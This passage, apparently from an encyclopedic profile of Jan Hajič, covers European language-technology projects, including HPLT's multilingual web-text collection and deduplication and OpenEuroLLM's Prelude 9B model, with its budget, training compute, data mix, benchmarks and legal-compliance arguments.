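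Two EU projects followed this up, and Hajič led or co-led the Czech part of each. European Language Grid (2019–2021) built a shared online catalogue where laboratories and companies could offer their tools and data. Its page *National Competence Centre Czech Republic* carries his biography. European Language Equality (2021–2023) used the catalogue to measure the gap again and drew up a plan to close it by 2030. English was still far ahead of German, French and Spanish, and most other languages were well behind those three.

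A count like this depends on what people have registered in the catalogue, and it gives ten poor tools more weight than one good one. Still, the order of the languages is hard to dispute, and there is the same imbalance in the amount of text available for training language models.

### HPLT

High Performance Language Technologies (HPLT), which Hajič coordinated from September 2022 to 2025, aimed to collect text on a large scale and give it away. His partners were the universities of Edinburgh, Helsinki, Oslo and Turku, the Spanish company Prompsit, and two national computing organisations, CESNET in Czechia and Sigma2 in Norway. The text came from web crawls, copies of web pages that the Internet Archive and Common Crawl had saved over many years.

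Most of a saved page is unusable material such as program code, menus, advertisements and cookie notices, so the first step is to extract the main text. A classifier then identifies the language, largely from short sequences of letters. This is easy for a long Czech article but difficult for a single line that could be Czech or Slovak. Small error rates matter because some languages have far more documents than others. A classifier that mistook one in a thousand of the 18 billion English documents for Czech would add 18 million English documents to a Czech collection of about 108 million.

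The next problem is repetition. Hundreds of sites may carry the same news agency report with small changes, and a model trained on all the copies wastes computing time and is more likely to memorise the text. Nobody can compare billions of documents pair by pair. A common shortcut, MinHash, treats each document as a set of short word sequences and defines the similarity of documents A and B as

J = (number of sequences in both A and B) / (number of sequences in A or B or both)

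A hash function turns each sequence into an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number is J. The program repeats this with many hash functions, sorts the results into *b* groups of *r* numbers, and compares two documents only if they agree on every number in at least one group. The probability of that is

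1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

With 20 groups of five numbers, for example, two documents with a similarity of 0.8 have a 99.96% chance of being compared, while two with a similarity of 0.2 have a 0.6% chance. The program therefore finds nearly all the close copies and skips nearly everything else.

Filtering then removes documents that look useless for training, such as lists of keywords written for search engines. A strict filter leaves cleaner text but less of it, and this trade-off is harder for Maltese than for English.

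HPLT's first release contained 5.6 trillion tokens in 75 languages, drawn from 1.8 petabytes of web crawls, according to the abstract in CORE's *Biblio at Institute of Formal and Applied Linguistics*. It also contained 96 million pairs of matching segments for translation across 18 language pairs, an average of more than five million per language pair. By comparison, the IBM group had extracted three million sentence pairs from Hansard for French and English.

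Version 3.0, which was out by September 2025, covers 198 languages and takes up 50 terabytes in compressed form. Hajič gave the figures for Czech and English:

| | Czech | English | English ÷ Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 107.8 million | 18.06 billion | 168 |
| Tokens | 126 billion | 16.28 trillion | 129 |
| Characters | 368 billion | 72.34 trillion | 197 |

The English-to-Czech ratio is smaller in tokens than in characters because the program that cuts text into tokens splits Czech words into more pieces. Czech tokens average 2.9 characters and English tokens 4.4, so the token count overstates the size of the Czech collection relative to the English one. The English total may include more repeated text, however, because Hajič noted exceptions for English, Russian and Chinese, apparently in the removal of duplicates. Either way, English has over a hundred times as much text as Czech,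 which is far from the worst-supported language in Europe.

HPLT originally aimed to deliver models as well as data, and its first release included translation models and large language models. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, in the project's third month, and commercial companies were soon spending far more on such models than a university consortium could. Data became HPLT's main product. When Hajič summed up the project in September 2025, he put the data first and described its language models as encoders, which turn text into numbers for tasks such as search or classification but do not generate text. By then he was also coordinating OpenEuroLLM, which had a €34 million budget to build a generative language model.

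## OpenEuroLLM and his case for open European models, 2025–2026

OpenEuroLLM, which Hajič coordinates from Charles University, began on 1 February 2025 and is due to run for three years. The co-lead is AMD Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory that the American chipmaker AMD bought in 2024. The technical lead is Sampo Pyysalo of the University of Turku, according to OpenEuroLLM (2025). Hajič's role has mostly been to run the consortium and speak for it, and its announcements do not credit him personally with designing its models.

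The 20 partners include universities, companies such as Germany's Aleph Alpha, and several centres that run Europe's public supercomputers. Five partners, including Charles University, had already worked together on HPLT. The original plan was to cover the 24 official EU languages and eight languages of countries negotiating to join. Hajič told UK Forum that the consortium would also try to add widely spoken languages that matter for Europe's trade with the rest of the world.

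### Money and computing time

Published figures for the budget differ. Meyer (2025), in *AI's English focus puts many countries at a disadvantage*, gave €37.4 million. TechCrunch's *Open source LLMs hit Europe's digital sovereignty roadmap*, published the same month, reported that about €20 million of this came from the EU. Expats.cz's *Charles University leads EU challenger to OpenAI and DeepSeek language models* (2025) gave €34 million, or 854 million crowns. Sedlák's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi* still put the budget at about 860 million crowns when Prelude came out.

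None of these reports explains the difference, and the EU's share is consistent with either budget. Hajič's June 2025 slides, *OpenEuroLLM* (Hajič, 2025), gave the co-funding rate as "25/50%". This presumably means that partners find a quarter or half of their costs elsewhere, so the EU pays between 50% and 75% of the total. The EU's €20 million would be 53% of the larger budget and 59% of the smaller one. The Czech education ministry covers part of the rest.

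Neither total includes time on supercomputers. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that allocates this time, measures it in GPU hours (one graphics processor working for one hour). By June 2025 the project had 3 million hours on Leonardo in Italy and 1.5 million on LUMI in Finland. In December it received more than 10 million on four machines. At an assumed price of €2 an hour, the December allocation alone would be worth about €20 million, as much as the EU's cash contribution.

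### Doubts at the launch

Even counting computing time, the project is small. Meyer called its budget "a pittance" compared with the first $100 billion of Stargate, an American programme to build AI infrastructure. The organisers' best answer was that they already had HPLT's data. Hajič did not deny that Europe was late. The headline of his 2025 interview with Sedlák on the Czech news site Lupa.cz reads, in translation, "It's late, everything takes time in the EU, but we'll do it".

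Other critics thought the consortium was too large. TechCrunch reported that Anastasia Stasenko, a co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, doubted that more than 20 organisations could be as focused as a private company. Yasser Jadidi of Aleph Alpha told Meyer that open-source projects often have many contributors without suffering for it. That is true, but a grant ties its partners to a budget and a list of tasks, whereas open-source volunteers can join and leave freely. Hajič later conceded part of the critics' point in OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), where he called building a model within a large consortium "a challenging task". He gave credit to "especially the core partners", which suggests that a smaller group did much of the work.

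André Martins, a researcher at the translation company Unbabel, objected that the EU was already supporting EuroLLM, a project with similar aims and nearly the same name. Hajič said he hoped the two could cooperate. His June 2025 slides list EuroLLM as an informal partner, and within a year the two projects had jointly produced a large synthetic dataset for languages with little text of their own. They still train separate models of about the same size, so the cooperation has not removed the duplication.

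Mistral, the French company behind Europe's best-known models, is not a partner. Hajič told TechCrunch that he had approached the company but no serious discussion followed. Without Mistral, the consortium misses out on a good deal of experience. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that independent tests in October 2026 ranked Large 4 as the best model from outside the United States and China.

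### The route to Prelude 9B

In February 2025 the organisers thought an intermediate model might be possible within a year, and Hajič gave TechCrunch mid-2026 as the target for a first release. The consortium started with small models to test its data. In July 2025 OpenEuroLLM (2025) and HPLT released models with 2.15 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), each trained on 100 billion tokens of HPLT text. In August OpenEuroLLM (2025) published a comparison of open datasets, for which it trained models of four sizes on each dataset and tested them during training. Models trained on a high-quality selection from Nemotron-CC, a collection of web text from the chipmaker Nvidia, consistently performed best, followed by those trained on DCLM. Both datasets became sources for Prelude.

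In March 2026 Hajič warned that the project still needed more computing time for its final models, despite the 10 million hours. The project then planned to release a model with 8 billion parameters "by next summer", which presumably meant the summer of 2026. It released the model in early December with 9 billion parameters, about five months after the mid-2026 target and 14 months before the end of the project.

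### How Prelude works

Like the trigram model in IBM's Candide, Prelude predicts what comes next in a text, but it uses far more context. For most of its training it used up to 4,096 tokens, and the consortium later extended this to about 256,000. The design closely follows Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but the consortium trained Prelude's parameters from scratch.

The program first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a list of 4,096 numbers. These lists pass through 36 layers, in which each token's list takes in information from the tokens before it. At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In training, the penalty for each prediction is

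loss = −ln p(correct next token)

If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. After each batch of about 8.4 million tokens, the training program shifted all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowered the loss, and it did this nearly 1.2 million times.

The most distinctively European part of the model is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Its vocabulary has about 262,000 entries. In a test on Wikipedia articles in 38 languages, it needed 2.12 tokens per word, 8% fewer than the 2.31 needed by the consortium's own version with half the vocabulary, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026). But a vocabulary this large needs large tables to link tokens to lists of numbers, and these take up 2.15 billion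 parameters, almost a quarter of the model.

A common rule of thumb puts the work of training at six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections:

6 × 9.1 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations

Prelude was trained on 1,024 of Leonardo's Nvidia A100 processors. A standard A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second in the number format Prelude uses, and large training runs often reach around 40% of that maximum. If Prelude's run did too, it took roughly seven weeks. The consortium is already working on a model with 32 billion parameters, which the table treats as being trained on the same number of tokens.

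| Model | Operations | GPU hours on A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Prelude, 9.1 billion parameters | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1.2 million |
| Next model, 32 billion parameters | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 million |

The two runs would use over half of a 10-million-hour allocation, not counting failed runs, experiments or later training. This comparison is rough, because an hour on a newer machine such as Jupiter does more work. Hajič's warning in March looks justified, at least if the project wants to train a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

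### What it learned from

English, mathematics and code make up 80% of the training data, and all the other languages share the remaining 20%. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the release announcement, counts 35 languages. The average for the 34 besides English is then

10 trillion × 0.20 / 34 ≈ 59 billion tokens

The project page, also titled OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, gives the number of languages as 36, as does the description of the intermediate checkpoints. With 36 languages, the average falls to 57 billion. Some of the confusion may come from how varieties are counted, since OpenEuroLLM split the 36 languages into 41 codes, including separate codes for the two written forms of Norwegian.

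The average is a rough guide, because real shares will be far from equal. HPLT's Czech collection alone is about twice the average, though that count used a different tokenizer. Czech was therefore probably limited by the mix the consortium chose, not by the supply of text. A large share of English can help a multilingual model, because some of what it learns in one language carries over to others. Still, a project for Europe's languages spent most of its training on English, mathematics and code.

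### How good it is

OpenEuroLLM reports that Prelude is consistently among the strongest open models it tested on multilingual benchmarks. In English, Prelude is "broadly competitive" with other models of its size that come with their training data.

KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026) reports that Prelude has a higher average on the German tests than EuroLLM 1.5 9B, the Swiss Apertus 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3.5 9B is clearly better than Prelude in German, although the two have about the same average across languages. These are the consortium's own tests, and it has not specifically checked whether any of the German questions were also in the training data.

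That is a good result for a first model, especially against EuroLLM and Apertus, its closest European rivals. But it falls well short of what Hajič hoped for in March 2025, when he spoke of competing with the models that would be available three years later. Prelude competes with small models, whereas Mistral's Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, and even Large 4 scored below open models from four Chinese companies on the index Downing cited.

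### Can open data prove compliance?

Hajič's main argument for openness is legal. He told UK Forum that if everything is open, from the training data to the final model, the project can prove that it meets all European regulations. He also told Meyer that for high-risk uses, the AI Act requires a lot of reporting and a company needs to know what is inside the model.

Open data makes it easier to check what a model was trained on. A publisher can search for its own articles, and a regulator does not have to rely on the developer's description. Prelude's release includes the summary of training data that the AI Act requires, and goes well beyond it by including the data for the main training phase, the code, the logs and many intermediate versions, all under a licence that allows commercial use. But the data can also show that a developer broke the law, and it cannot settle disputed legal questions,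 such as whether a particular use of a text was permissible.

Copyright also limits how open the data can be. Hajič told TechCrunch that the aim was to make everything open, but that some data could not be redistributed. European law may allow a developer to train on a text without allowing it to publish a copy. In his June slides, Hajič promised "fully inspectable data", which is a weaker commitment than letting anyone download the data, and probably a more realistic one.

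Permissively licensed text may offer a way around the problem. OpenEuroLLM helped to develop MixtureVitae, a dataset of such text, and reports that the dataset matches or beats DCLM and another strong collection that lacks such permissions. Prelude's announced sources include DCLM but not MixtureVitae. If the permissive data is as good as the consortium reports, using more of it would greatly strengthen Hajič's argument.

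The release is incomplete for now. In the last fifth of training, about 2 trillion tokens, the program made gradually smaller corrections to the model's parameters. In early December, the consortium was still preparing the data from this phase for release. As GeekRadar pointed out, researchers can compare the versions of the model from before and after this phase, but they cannot repeat the whole run or check all the data for compliance.

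### Privacy and personal names

Discussing the EU's digital laws with Meyer, Hajič said, "We believe we can live with all of them." He said that work on HPLT had already dealt with copyright and most privacy questions. The remaining difficulty was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. He planned to delete people's names wherever the program found them, but admitted that automatic deletion might miss some.

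Removing names from text is difficult, particularly in Czech. *Svoboda* is a common surname and also the word for "freedom", and its endings change with case in both uses. A program that deletes only the clear cases leaves some people's names in, while one that also deletes doubtful cases damages ordinary sentences. Deleting a name may not be enough to hide someone's identity, because "the mayor of" a small town in a given year identifies one person. A model trained on text without names also could not identify who wrote a novel or led a government.

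The Prelude announcement does not mention removing names, and much of the data comes from collections that other groups compiled. The project lists sharing its anonymisation tools among its goals, but until it publishes an error rate for them, Hajič's confident statement about the GDPR remains a prediction. His broader claim has better support, since a publicly funded group trained and released a competitive small model in the EU.

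### Small firms, small languages and independence

When the project started, Hajič argued in a Charles University press release that European firms need open access to good AI to compete globally. He also argued that public bodies could use it to provide services and that multilingual models would preserve linguistic and cultural diversity. Edouard Geoffrois, who directs ALT-EDIC, a partner organisation for European language technology, added that small businesses might be unable to pay for large commercial models or might want to run a model themselves.

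Prelude's parameters take up about 18 gigabytes, so a firm can run it locally on a single graphics card with enough memory. But a firm can also run Qwen3.5 9B locally, and that model would probably be better for German. Prelude makes more sense for a firm that has to document where the model's training data came from, or one that wants to adapt a model to a specialized field and can start from Prelude's earlier versions.

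The argument about languages is strongest for those that commercial developers neglect, but there is little evidence of how well the models work in them. OpenEuroLLM warns that Prelude works best in languages with plenty of text. Its in-depth evaluations cover German, Norwegian and Finnish, none of which is among the worst-supported languages in Europe. In his slides, Hajič sets a longer-term goal of having manually translated or checked benchmarks in every language. Without them, nobody can say with much confidence how useful Prelude is in Maltese or Albanian.

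Hajič's last argument is that a good model built in Europe would be worthwhile even if it were not the best. How far Prelude was built in Europe depends on what one counts. A European consortium trained it on a public machine in Bologna, but the machine has American processors, the model's design comes from Alibaba, some of its most important data comes from Nvidia, and the project's co-lead belongs to AMD. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to Europe, Prelude would keep working, but its successors would be hard to train.

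Europe does gain people who know how to train such a model, along with tools and records that others can reuse. Chinese or American weights do not provide these, however good they are. This seems to be the best reason for the project, and it holds even if few companies ever use Prelude. It would be a poor reason to keep paying for models indefinitely if they fell further behind.

### Safety

Hajič publicly argues for the project on grounds of legal compliance, access and independence. The sources consulted contain no statement by him on catastrophic risks from AI. The project also aims for more safety evaluations in European languages, which could be useful because developers test their models mostly in English.

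Prelude has had no safety training. It continues whatever text it receives, including a harmful request, and OpenEuroLLM warns against using it as a chatbot or for high-stakes decisions. The direct danger is limited, because much more capable open models are already available. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, about 18 times the estimate for Prelude. The consortium promised a version with further training "in the next few weeks", but in early December its page still listed the instruction-following model as work in progress.
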